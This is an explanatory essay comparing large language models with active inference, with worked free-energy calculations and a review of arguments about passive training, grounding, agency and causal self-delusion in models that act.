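# Large language models and active inference: missing loops, hybrid agents and claims of safer agency

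## What active inference asks of an agent, and what a language model is

Active inference is a theory from computational neuroscience of how agents perceive, learn and act. Karl Friston of University College London and many collaborators have worked on it since the late 2000s. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of how its sensations arise, and perceiving, learning and acting are all ways of keeping the model and the sensations consistent. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference about the causes of sensory signals. Active inference extends this idea to movement and choice.

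A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then adjust it with further training, and often connect it to tools such as a search engine or a computer's command line.

Prediction is central to both active inference and language models, so researchers have compared them closely. Some, including Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, argue that a system that learns passively from text misses something essential that living agents get by acting. Others have built hybrid agents that combine a language model with an explicit active inference procedure, hoping to make them safer or better grounded. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it refers to. Judging the argument or the hybrid agents takes a fairly exact understanding of what active inference requires and how much of it a language model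 already has.

### The agent, the world and the boundary between them

An agent cannot directly observe the state of the world, which researchers in the field call the hidden state. It receives only observations. In the paper that introduced *pymdp*, an open-source Python library for building active inference agents, Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that has to work out the time of day and whether it has rained, but can sense only the brightness of the light and the humidity of the air. Darkness is evidence that it is evening, while humidity is evidence that it has rained but doesn't indicate the time of day.

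To draw such conclusions, the agent needs a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over observations and the hidden states that cause them, including the effects of the agent's own actions. The model is called generative because it can be run forwards, by picking a state and drawing the observations it would produce. In perception, the agent runs the model backwards, from observations to probable states. The literature calls the resulting probabilities the agent's "beliefs", without implying anything about consciousness.

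The generative process is the world that actually produces the observations, and it need not match the agent's model. In *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study*, Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used this difference to simulate people misreading bar charts. They made the observations drift towards the labelled ticks on the axis but left this drift out of the simulated readers' own models, so the readers could misjudge a bar and had no way to detect their bias.

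A boundary called the Markov blanket separates an agent from its world. In *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2020) use the usual partition, in which external states belong to the world, internal states belong to the agent, and the blanket consists of observations and actions. The world affects the agent only through observations, and the agent affects the world only through actions. Once the state of the blanket is known, internal states give no further information about external states, or vice versa. An animal's blanket is roughly its sense organs and muscles. The same paper simulates a conversation between two agents whose blanket is the words they exchange, so each agent's internal states are part of the other's external world.

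The agent senses and acts through this boundary in a repeating cycle called the action-perception loop. The pymdp library implements this cycle as a short program loop. The environment returns an observation, the agent updates its beliefs about the hidden states and about which course of action to follow, and then it selects an action, which changes the environment and hence the next observation. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) lists three ways for an agent to bring its model and its sensations closer together: it can revise its beliefs about the present (perception), revise the model's parameters (learning), or change the world so that its observations change (action).

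### The four parts of a discrete model

Most working models in this field are discrete, meaning that time moves in steps and the world is in one of a finite number of states. These models are called partially observable Markov decision processes. They are "partially observable" because the agent never sees the state itself, and "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. A designer specifies such a model with four arrays of numbers, conventionally labelled A, B, C and D.

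For example, suppose an assistant must deliver a report to a user who wants either a short version or a long one, and the assistant doesn't know which. It can deliver one version now, or it can ask first. The user's reply will point to the right version only 90% of the time, because people sometimes misread questions or answer hastily.

| Part | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation, given each hidden state | The reply matches the user's real wish with probability 0.9. Delivering the right version produces success, the wrong one failure |
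| B | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | The user's wish stays the same. Actions change only the stage of the task (asked, delivered, idle) |
| C | Prior preferences: a probability distribution over outcomes that encodes what the agent aims for | Success 0.8, neutral 0.18, failure 0.02 at each step, and no preference between one reply and another |
| D | Initial beliefs about the state | Short 0.5, long 0.5 |

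C assigns probabilities to outcomes, as a forecast does, but it serves as the agent's goal. The agent plans as though it expected success 80% of the time, and picks the actions that would make this expectation come true. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, remarks that in practice such preferences function much like a reward. Notation varies between papers. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, use C for prior beliefs about how states will change and write the preferences with a small *c*.

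The designer can fill in the arrays by hand or let the agent learn them. Usually, a learning agent counts how often it has inferred each pairing of state and observation, then turns the counts into probabilities. The practical difficulty is the model's size. Heins and colleagues note that a model of an object with a thousand possible identities and a thousand possible locations needs two lists of a thousand numbers if it treats identity and location separately, but a single list of a million if it treats them together. Someone has to find the separation that keeps the model small, which is hard to do by hand for open-ended tasks.

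### Variational free energy

Suppose the assistant asks, and the user replies "short". What should it now believe?

The theory starts from surprise, which has an exact meaning here: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to an observation, −ln p(o). An observation with probability 1 has zero surprise, and rarer observations have more. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. To compute surprise exactly, the agent would have to add up the probability of the observation under every possible hidden state, and in a realistic model there are far too many. So it works with a quantity it can compute, the variational free energy F, which is never smaller than the surprise. Writing q(s) for the agent's belief about the state after the observation and p(s) for its belief before,

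$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\,]}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}[\ln p(o \mid s)]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Complexity therefore measures how much the agent's new belief differs from its earlier one, and accuracy measures how well the new belief explains the observation. F is low when the new belief explains the observation well and departs no further from the earlier belief than the observation warrants.

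The reply "short" shows the trade-off between complexity and accuracy. If the assistant ignores the reply and stays at 50–50, complexity is zero, accuracy is −1.204, and F is 1.204 nats. If it becomes certain that the user wants the short version, accuracy improves to −0.105, but complexity rises to 0.693, and F is about 0.80. If it moves to 90–10, complexity is 0.368, accuracy is −0.325, and F is 0.693, the lowest value any belief can give. Bayes' rule gives the same 90–10 belief, and 0.693 is exactly the surprise of the reply, −ln 0.5. In a model this small, the agent could have applied Bayes' rule directly. Minimizing F is useful when there are too many states to sum over.

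The agent does not use prior preferences in this calculation. Heins and colleagues explain that it uses them only when choosing what to do, because only future outcomes are still undecided.

### Expected free energy

A policy, in this literature, is a sequence of actions under consideration. The agent cannot compute the free energy of observations it has not yet had, so it scores each policy by its expected free energy G, a sum over the future steps τ of the policy π:

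$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau}\Big( -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[\,q(s_\tau \mid o_\tau,\pi)\,\|\,q(s_\tau \mid \pi)\,]\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p^{*}(o_\tau)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}\Big)$$

Epistemic value is the expected gain of information about hidden states. To calculate it, one measures how far each observation the policy might bring would shift the agent's beliefs, then averages over the possible observations. Pragmatic value is the average log probability of the outcomes under the prior preferences, p*, the distribution C. It is never above zero, so it is easier to treat its negative as a penalty that grows as outcomes become less preferred. Both terms carry a minus sign in G, so the best policy is the one with the lowest G.

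Some papers rearrange the same quantity into risk and ambiguity. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) describes risk as the distance between the outcomes a policy would bring and the preferred ones, and ambiguity as the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state. When the agent is also unsure of its A and B arrays, *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) includes what it expects to learn about them.

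Back to the report. The assistant compares two plans, each two steps long. In one it asks, then delivers whichever version the reply indicates (treated here as a single action). In the other it delivers a version at once on a guess, then waits. The costs of the possible results come straight from C:

- success: −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats
- neutral: −ln 0.18 = 1.715 nats
- failure: −ln 0.02 = 3.912 nats

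In the plan that begins with a question, the assistant delivers nothing while asking, so the result of that step is neutral and adds 1.715 to the step's score. Before asking, its uncertainty about the user's wish is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. After the reply, its belief is 90–10 one way or the other, which leaves an uncertainty of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats. The question therefore provides 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information, which is subtracted to give the step a score of 1.715 − 0.368 = 1.347.

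Next, the assistant delivers. It succeeds with probability 0.9, so the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 3.912 = 0.592. The outcome also reveals what the user wanted, which removes the remaining 0.325 nats of uncertainty. The step's score is therefore 0.592 − 0.325 = 0.267, which brings the plan's total to 1.347 + 0.267 = 1.614.

In the plan that begins with a guess, success and failure are equally likely, so the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.223 + 0.5 × 3.912 = 2.068. The result fully reveals the user's wish, and subtracting this information gain of 0.693 gives the step a score of 1.374. The assistant learns nothing new by then waiting, which adds a penalty of 1.715 and brings the total to 3.089.

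| Plan and step | Expected cost | Information gained | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1.715 | 0.368 | 1.347 |
| Deliver what the reply indicates | 0.592 | 0.325 | 0.267 |
| **Ask, then deliver** | 2.307 | 0.693 | **1.614** |
| Deliver on a guess | 2.068 | 0.693 | 1.374 |
| Wait | 1.715 | 0 | 1.715 |
| **Deliver, then wait** | 3.782 | 0.693 | **3.089** |

(Differences in the last digit come from rounding.)

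The assistant therefore asks the question. The agent turns scores into choices by giving each policy a probability proportional to exp(−γG), where γ sets how sharply it favours the better score. With γ = 1, it asks the question about 81% of the time, and with pymdp's default of γ = 16, it practically always does.

Asking scores better here because the agent gets the information early enough to prevent a probable failure, so the usual explanation, that the agent asks out of curiosity, is misleading. Both plans gain 0.693 nats of information in total, because the guesser also learns what the user wanted, but too late to use it. The whole difference of 1.48 nats comes from the cost column. Expected free energy makes the agent look far enough ahead to see the benefit of asking early. When only the first step is scored, the plans nearly tie, at 1.347 against 1.374.

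The result also depends on how the designer frames the task. If the episode ended after an immediate delivery, with no waiting step, guessing would score 1.374 and beat asking first, which scores 1.614. If questions irritate the user, the designer can write that into C, and the assistant will still ask unless the added penalty for a question exceeds 1.48 nats. The formula determines how to trade information against preferences once someone has chosen the states, the preferences and the horizon, but it provides no method for making those choices.

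### A principle and the models built on it

Active inference comes from the more general free energy principle, but the two have a different standing. The principle is mathematical. It lets one describe any system that keeps a boundary and returns to characteristic states *as if* it were minimizing variational free energy. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, grant that the principle is not falsifiable as a mathematical statement, but add that anyone who commits to a specific generative model commits to a falsifiable theory. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, separates active inference from the principle altogether and derives a scheme for perception and action from standard approximation methods, without expected free energy.

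The simulated chart readers are an example of a testable model. Goldwyn and colleagues ran two of them 9,610 times each. A reader that estimated the average of two bars in one glance was right 92% of the time, and one that measured each bar separately was right 98% of the time, with errors in different places. Human readers might well show a different pattern, which would make the model wrong. Nobody has yet fitted it to human data, so for now it is a quantitative hypothesis. In what follows, the success or failure of an experiment with an active inference agent is treated as evidence about that agent's design, not about the principle.

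### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the first and largest stage of training, developers feed it text from books, websites and computer code, and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. The quantity to be minimized, the loss, is

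$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where x_t is the token at position t and θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.25, that position adds 1.386 nats to the loss. An algorithm then nudges the weights so that the probability would have been a little higher; at 0.5 the position would add only 0.693. Over trillions of tokens the network comes to pick up grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about how events tend to follow one another, since all of these help to predict text. To produce text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

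After pretraining, a language model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. They usually show it examples of good responses, then have people pick the better response from each of many pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, typically with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

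Reinforcement learning also works without human raters where a computer can check the result. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, often at great length, and a program verifies the answer or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the attempts that pass more probable. In this stage the model trains on its own attempts, so what it does now affects what it learns from next.

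Finally, developers connect the model to tools. The model can output a command, such as a search query or a line of code, which other software runs. That software adds the result to the text the model reads before it continues. The weights normally stay fixed during this use, so whatever the model picks up during a task is available only while it remains in that text.

### What they share, and what next-token training leaves out

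The loss of a language model is surprise in exactly the sense used in active inference, the negative log probability of what came next, and in both cases a predictive model improves by reducing it. Kenny writes that a biological agent must predict its sensations in much the same way as language models predict text. Surprise is easier to compute for a language model because there are no explicit hidden states to sum over, so the surprise of each token can be computed directly, without a free energy bound.

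Kenny also describes a limit to the parallel. A language model's predictions follow from the preceding text and the statistics of language. An organism's predictions also depend on the requirement that its future sensations stay within the range that keeps it alive, and it acts to make those predictions come true. Next-token training has no counterpart to this requirement, which the discrete scheme represents as C, the agent's prior preferences. The model assigns probabilities to text according to how likely it is, and the loss does not take into account whether the text would be good or bad for anyone.

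Training has no action-perception loop either. The text exists before training starts, and a poor prediction changes the weights but never the next token in the corpus. This is passive training, in which the network learns from fixed data that it neither chose nor influenced. It matters mostly for B, the part of the model that covers the effects of actions. Written text describes many actions and what happened afterwards, so a network can learn a great deal from it about the consequences of actions in general. But the corpus cannot supply a case in which the network itself acted and then observed the result.

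A network that predicts dialogue well may encode hidden states, such as who is speaking and what they want, because that helps prediction. But the training objective does not require a separate belief that one could read off and check, like the assistant's 90–10 after the user's reply, and it includes no step that updates such a belief or compares policies. A model trained only on next tokens may well respond to a request for a report with "Short or long?" because people in its training text often asked such things. The active inference agent asks because 1.61 is lower than 3.09, and it would stop asking if the reply were worthless or the drawbacks of asking were too great. The two can behave identically in many ordinary cases, but differ once those drawbacks change in a way that the training text does not reflect.

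Friston and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that a system can learn to infer but cannot learn to be curious. They reason that the value of information depends on what the agent currently believes, which changes with every observation, so no fixed mapping from observations to expected free energy exists. This argument is sound for a system that reacts only to its latest observation. It is weaker for a language model, which reads the whole preceding text at every step. That text contains the evidence on which beliefs at that point should rest, and a fixed mapping from entire histories could in principle take it into account. Next-token training does not require such a mapping, though other training might.

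*Active inference goes to school*, an article on learning in the age of language models, calls the learning of current models passive, whereas an active inference agent builds its model by engaging with its surroundings. This is accurate for training on a fixed corpus, but it fits poorly with reinforcement learning, where the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Human feedback also provides at least a stand-in for preferences, and when a model uses tools, its output changes what it reads next. But none of these additions gives the model an explicit A, B, C and D, or a score for each policy with separate terms for information and preferences that a designer can inspect.

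## The argument that passively trained models miss something essential

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generating meaning* that a network trained on text cannot learn from books everything that an agent learns by acting. If it could, its lack of an action-perception loop would not by itself make it worse off. In their account, an organism uses its generative model to stay alive, so the model must capture and control what the organism will sense when it moves. Each movement also tests the model against the world. Pezzulo and colleagues consider such testing essential to developing genuine understanding, and generative AI systems do none of it because they learn passively.

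Three of the five authors returned to the argument a year later in *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025). They focus mainly on robots and compare three ways of developing them: training them on ever more human data, letting them learn by acting on their physical surroundings, and letting them learn in the company of people. They put the objections to passive training more tentatively this time, often as questions. For instance, they ask whether a book about carpentry enables an AI to know how to make a chair.

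The case consists of five arguments, and evidence against one may not affect the others. "Understanding" also has more than one meaning in them. Sometimes it means a capacity that experiments can test, such as predicting the result of a new action. At other times it requires a system to have a stake in what it is talking about, and correct prediction alone would not be enough.

### Choosing what to learn from

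A language model in pretraining cannot choose what to read, skip or look up next, as people do all the time. Even looking is selective, because an eye movement or some other action precedes almost every sensation. *Active inference goes to school* describes how people also seek out material they expect to make progress on, as Sudoku players do when they skip puzzles that are too easy or too hard. Pezzulo and colleagues infer from this contrast that agents who select their own inputs build richer and more adaptive models, particularly of the things that matter to them.

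One can calculate the benefit in a simple case. Suppose a dial has 1,024 settings, and a lamp is off up to some unknown setting and on above it. A learner that can turn the dial finds the switching point in at most 10 tries by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. A learner that only receives records of the lamp at randomly chosen settings also finds it eventually, but needs about 1,500 records on average, because it can't be certain until it has seen the settings immediately below and above the switching point.

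In this example, choosing saves a great deal of data and leads to the same knowledge in the end. But if nobody recorded what happened near the switching point, a million more records from elsewhere on the dial would not help. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that agency in learning may be unnecessary given large and diverse enough datasets, because the data could cover every relevant contingency.

The argument therefore holds only if the data leave out something important. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that language datasets do. They reject what they call the assumption of data completeness, that a dataset can contain all the essential characteristics of language use. They point out that conversation also consists of gestures, tones, pauses and things left unsaid, little of which reaches a text corpus. But audio and video recordings would restore some of this without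 giving the learner any choice, so at least part of the gap is due to the kind of data and not to the learner's passivity.

A passive learner can also benefit from another system's exploration. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a large model by reinforcement learning, had it generate about 800,000 examples of reasoning, and then trained smaller models to imitate them. Trial and error was still necessary, but the large model did it instead of the smaller ones.

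A passively trained system would refute the argument if it matched an active learner even in situations its data did not cover. If it matched the active learner only where its data were rich, choosing one's own data would still be valuable, but as a way to learn from less data.

### Testing a model by intervening

Organisms also change things and observe the result. When an animal moves, it predicts what it will sense, and a mismatch suggests that its model is wrong. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that relatively simple mechanisms let even primitive organisms distinguish the effects of their own movements from external events. They infer that a learner that intervenes can discover causes, while a passive one may learn only the statistical patterns in its data.

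*Active inference goes to school* cites an experiment with three-month-old infants, who cannot yet grasp objects properly and do not understand other people's goal-directed actions. After handling toys with Velcro mittens, the infants recognized the same action when an experimenter wearing something similar performed it. This is good evidence that acting helps infants understand action. But a three-month-old has no language and very little experience, so it has few other ways to learn about grasping. A learner with access to an enormous number of descriptions of grasping might not need to handle objects to understand it.

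Pretraining tests a network against interventions that people made and wrote about. But the network cannot test its own hypotheses during pretraining, and records of people's actions can mislead it about what those actions cause.

The argument would be seriously weakened if models that had only read about interventions could predict their results as well as the people who carry them out, and something close to this has happened in neuroscience. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026), an article in *Philosophies*, reports a study in which Luo and colleagues asked language models and human experts to predict the outcomes of neuroscience studies. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average and the experts 63.4%. Many new studies resemble earlier ones, so a model trained on the literature can probably predict many results by analogy, and it might do much worse in a field with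 fewer published studies. Still, the experts had spent their lives in an action-perception loop and the models had not, so intervening is evidently not necessary for predicting the results of many interventions.

The argument also concerns passive training, and developers now continue training models after that stage. Kulveit and colleagues, whom the *Philosophies* article discusses, therefore treat the missing feedback as a gap that newer models are closing.

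### Whether anything is at stake for the system

Organisms have to keep their bodies alive. They learn what is good or bad for them through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, and Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this shapes an organism's whole model of the world. A brain needs a model that supports useful action, which may not be the most accurate one. A language model has no body to regulate, so on this view nothing matters to it, and any meaning in its output comes from the people who wrote its training text or who read the output.

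Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, connect this with an old difficulty in AI. Anything a system knows could be relevant to what it should do next, and it cannot search through all of it each time. They argue that living things avoid this difficulty by perceiving their surroundings in terms of their needs from the start.

This has held up poorly as a prediction of what machines without needs can do. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are agents, report that people cannot distinguish ordinary conversations with these models from conversations with other people. They also report that researchers have declared the Winograd schema challenge obsolete. This challenge tested common sense by requiring a machine to work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models sometimes miss what a question implies, but they pick out relevant considerations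 well enough to show that doing so does not require a body.

Kiverstein and colleagues also want something that performance cannot establish, a machine that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They ask how engineers could build one and whether the free energy principle could help. Their answer depends on distinguishing two senses of "active inference". Two pendulums that swing into step can be described as inferring each other's hidden states. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference, because it is only a description and neither pendulum can change its relation to its surroundings. In "adaptive" active inference, the system selects actions that minimize expected free energy. Their example is a simulated bacterium, built by Tschantz and colleagues, that learned in this way to move along chemical gradients, as real bacteria do when they look for food.

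This distinguishes a bacterium from a pendulum, but it does not explain where norms come from. Expected free energy scores each policy against the prior preferences, C, regardless of who supplied them. If the designer of the report-delivering assistant had swapped the figures for success and failure, the same formula would have made the assistant pursue failure. A machine's preferences would be its own only if they arose from something it needs in order to continue.

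Enactive cognitive scientists, who see the mind as an outgrowth of the way living things maintain themselves, suggest that a robot without a metabolism could still have habits, meaning patterns of movement that last only as long as the robot keeps enacting them. The need to sustain those habits could give it norms. Kiverstein and colleagues think that active inference may be able to model this, but they acknowledge serious objections. Aguilera and colleagues have argued that the mathematics of the free energy principle applies only to systems that interact symmetrically with their environment, whereas an agent is supposed to be the source of its actions. Other critics object that organisms go through open-ended changes such as metamorphosis, whereas a system that returns to a steady state forgets its history. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems move between stable patterns without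 ever settling into one, and so can retain their history, but that as far as they know nobody has yet built the formal models this would take. Using active inference to select a hybrid agent's actions therefore does not by itself give the agent a stake in its work.

Barandiaran and Almendros apply similar standards to language models and reach a firmer verdict. They define an agent as something that produces or at least sustains itself, gets its norms from what it needs to continue, and is the source of its interactions with its environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions, but a patient in a nurse's care is not acting in this sense, even though the nurse serves the patient's needs. They argue that ChatGPT depends on people to maintain it, has no goal except a loss function that its developers chose, and does nothing until prompted.

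The charge that language models merely react is the weakest of these. The critics who make it accept that tools, memory and planning make a model more of a source of its own behaviour, and these additions have since made models much more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. According to the company's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they finished about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. A prompt starts such work, but after a few hours an agent responds mostly to its own earlier output.

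The point about norms still holds, because it concerns where a system's goals come from, not how well it pursues them. Only a machine whose goals arose from maintaining itself would count against it. The point also doesn't imply that there is any particular task language models can't do. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" that can carry out tasks structured by human purposes, and they criticize people who dismiss such systems as simple statistics.

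### Words without sensorimotor experience

Pezzulo and colleagues hold that human knowledge is grounded in physical experience, such as the lifting that gives meaning to the word "heavy", and that infants share this experience with others through gaze, gesture and turn-taking before they can speak. A language model learns words without the physical or conversational settings in which people used them. If grounding requires those settings, the model's words connect only to other words. Pezzulo and colleagues allow that training on images and on signals from a robot's body might give a system a better grounded notion of force or temperature.

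*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* replies directly to this argument. It agrees that somebody has to act in the world to build a model of it, but denies that every system has to build its own. People mostly try to say true things, and what they say depends on models they built by acting. A network that learns to predict their sentences takes on part of those models, so its words connect to the world through human language. People also learn from words alone, for example when they take an umbrella because a friend says it is raining. The paper accepts that nobody learns to ride a bicycle that way, and describes the grounding of language models as weak and partial.

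On this account, text should convey some parts of human experience better than others. The article summarizes a study by Xu and colleagues that compared people and language models on about 4,400 concepts. The models came close to people on qualities such as pleasantness, did clearly worse on sensory ones, and did worst on those that involve movement. Models with visual training did better than text-only ones on visual qualities. The models studied, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini, are several generations old, and responding to words about movement is very different from moving. But the results fit mediated grounding better than they fit the view that a model's words connect to nothing outside language.

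The article is less convincing when it moves from how models behave to what is inside them. Its author assumes that similar behaviour in similar environments points to similar world models, and offers the neuroscience result as evidence. But models that beat the experts by 18 percentage points are not behaving like the experts, and may well reach their answers in another way. The author is also inconsistent about whether language models have genuine understanding. The answer early on is "probably no", but a later passage describes their copy of the human model as good enough for true understanding.

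Mediated grounding does not need that assumption. If Paris stood on a different river, people would have written something different about it, and a model trained on their writing would answer differently. The model's answer therefore depends on a fact about Paris, however the network works internally. This gives the answer a real, if indirect, connection to the city, which is what grounding means, but it does not give the model the ability to move around there. To refute the claim that knowledge of movement requires movement, a model trained only on text would have to control an unfamiliar body skilfully at the first attempt.

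Birhane and McGann compare language models to an Airbus. We learn nothing important about how hummingbirds fly from an Airbus, they argue, and language models likewise are not an instance of human language. This is a fair warning against treating language models and human language as the same process. The comparison also illustrates the limits of the grounding argument, because an Airbus can fly even though it works differently from a hummingbird.

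### Whether human data sets a ceiling

Finally, Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that a system that learns only from human data may be confined to what people know and express. They argue that it cannot go beyond its training data or find anything new unless it can experiment or interact. They see interactive learning as a way past this limit, because acting in the world yields practically endless data. But they note that it also takes time, energy and computing power, wears out robots, and leaves people fewer opportunities for oversight.

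Passive training could limit models at several levels. The neuroscience study already rules out the lowest, that of an individual expert, because its language models outperformed individual experts by drawing on a literature too large for any one person to hold in mind. A more demanding test is whether a model can discover something that nobody knew.

By October 2026 AI systems had passed that test in mathematics. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a very large class. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found that this one depends on a completely new kind of code. Another result,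 answering a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, showed that a quantum computer with the right source of classical information can carry out any quantum operation efficiently. Most researchers had expected the opposite. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

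Human researchers were also close to solving some of these problems. Aaronson mentions one in quantum complexity that many colleagues had been closing in on, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread. What the model had seen is also disputed in the Navier–Stokes case. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems with Alpöge, had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. According to Willison, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. Leaked drafts could weaken the evidence from that one problem, but they could hardly account for hundreds of results across mathematics, some of them contrary to what experts believed. People did not steer the work closely either. Dent (2026)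 reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI attributes most of the October results to a single prompt given to a single agent.

A system that starts from human text can therefore go well beyond what people know. Whether it can do so through passive training alone depends on how OpenAI trained the model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's statement accompanying the October release, attributes the results to an internal frontier model. It says the average computation was equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but does not describe the training.

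Reinforcement learning very likely still played a part in the October proofs, because it is central to the published methods for training models to reason. Barandiaran and Almendros describe two of these methods. In one, a second network learns from human labels to score each step of an argument, and its scores are then used to train the language model. In the other, which DeepSeek used, the model produces several chains of reasoning for the same problem, and training favours the better ones. In both, the model learns from its own attempts. How much reinforcement learning contributed to the proofs, compared with pretraining, remains unsettled.

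If reinforcement learning was decisive, the proofs support Pezzulo and colleagues' claim that a learner has to try things out to get beyond its data. But the proofs would then count against the importance of a body, because the model would have tried things out in text, with no physical surroundings and no needs of its own. If pretraining was decisive, the claim fails for mathematics. One could test this by giving a network trained only on next-token prediction the same problems and the same time to work on them.

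Even a clear result from such a test would not apply to every subject. Mathematical theorems follow from axioms that are already in textbooks, so a model can discover one without observing anything new. But the result of an experiment that nobody has run is not in any text, and often can't be deduced from existing texts. A passive learner can predict the result, as the language models did in neuroscience, but someone or something has to run the experiment to check the prediction.

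## Why predicting actions is not the same as acting

A model that predicts what people do can also act, by doing at each step what it predicts a person would do next. Language models produce answers this way. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed that this can go wrong even if the model predicts people perfectly. People often act on information that is missing from records of their behaviour, so their recorded actions are evidence about the world. The model lacks that information when it acts, so if it treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence, it draws conclusions it has no grounds for. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

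This worry about passive training is narrower than the ones about bodies, needs and grounding. It is also more exact, because one can calculate when the error arises and how large it is.

### Two boxes and a private hint

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the error with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Their expert always knows where the prize is, but they note that the argument also holds for experts who are sometimes wrong. Suppose, then, the prize is equally likely to be in either box, and experts with a private hint open the right box 90% of the time. The recordings show which box each expert opened and what was inside, but not the hint.

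A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that experts open each box half the time and that the box they open contains the prize 90% of the time. When the model has to play, it has no hint, so it picks a box at random and gets box 1. How likely is the prize to be there?

If the model conditions on its choice, it treats the choice as one more recorded fact. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{open 1}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

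Here 0.9 and 0.1 are the probabilities that an expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. Neither applies to the model, which would have picked box 1 half the time wherever the prize was. To treat the choice as an intervention, one replaces both numbers with 0.5:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{open 1})) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* notation to mark an action imposed from outside the process that usually produces it. Such an action can affect what happens next, but it is not evidence about what was already true. The model can learn where the prize is by looking into the box it chose, but not from the choice itself.

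A model that conditions on its own choice predicts a 90% chance of winning but wins only 50% of the time. Its average surprise is 1.204 nats, compared with 0.693 for a model that predicts even odds. More recordings would not correct the prediction, because experts do win 90% of the time.

Opening the box corrects the error, so the error does most harm before the model has decided. Suppose the model could look inside before choosing. If its beliefs were 50–50, looking would provide 0.693 nats of information, but at 90–10 it would provide only 0.325. Conditioning on its own choice therefore more than halves the epistemic value of checking at the point when the model ought to check.

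### How the error grows over many steps

Unreliable feedback may not correct the error. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best but plays it only 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time.

Suppose each machine has a 20% chance of being the best, and the model tries machine 3 and loses. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the loss lowers machine 3's chance to 7.7%. If it conditions on the choice, the chance rises to 33%, because the choice is stronger evidence than the loss. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, but an expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best.

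Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. With conditioning, the player settled on a wrong machine in two runs, and in one of these it played the same bad machine 19 times. With intervention, the player chose the best machine almost every time in the last five rounds of all three runs. Three runs are very few, but the calculation explains the pattern.

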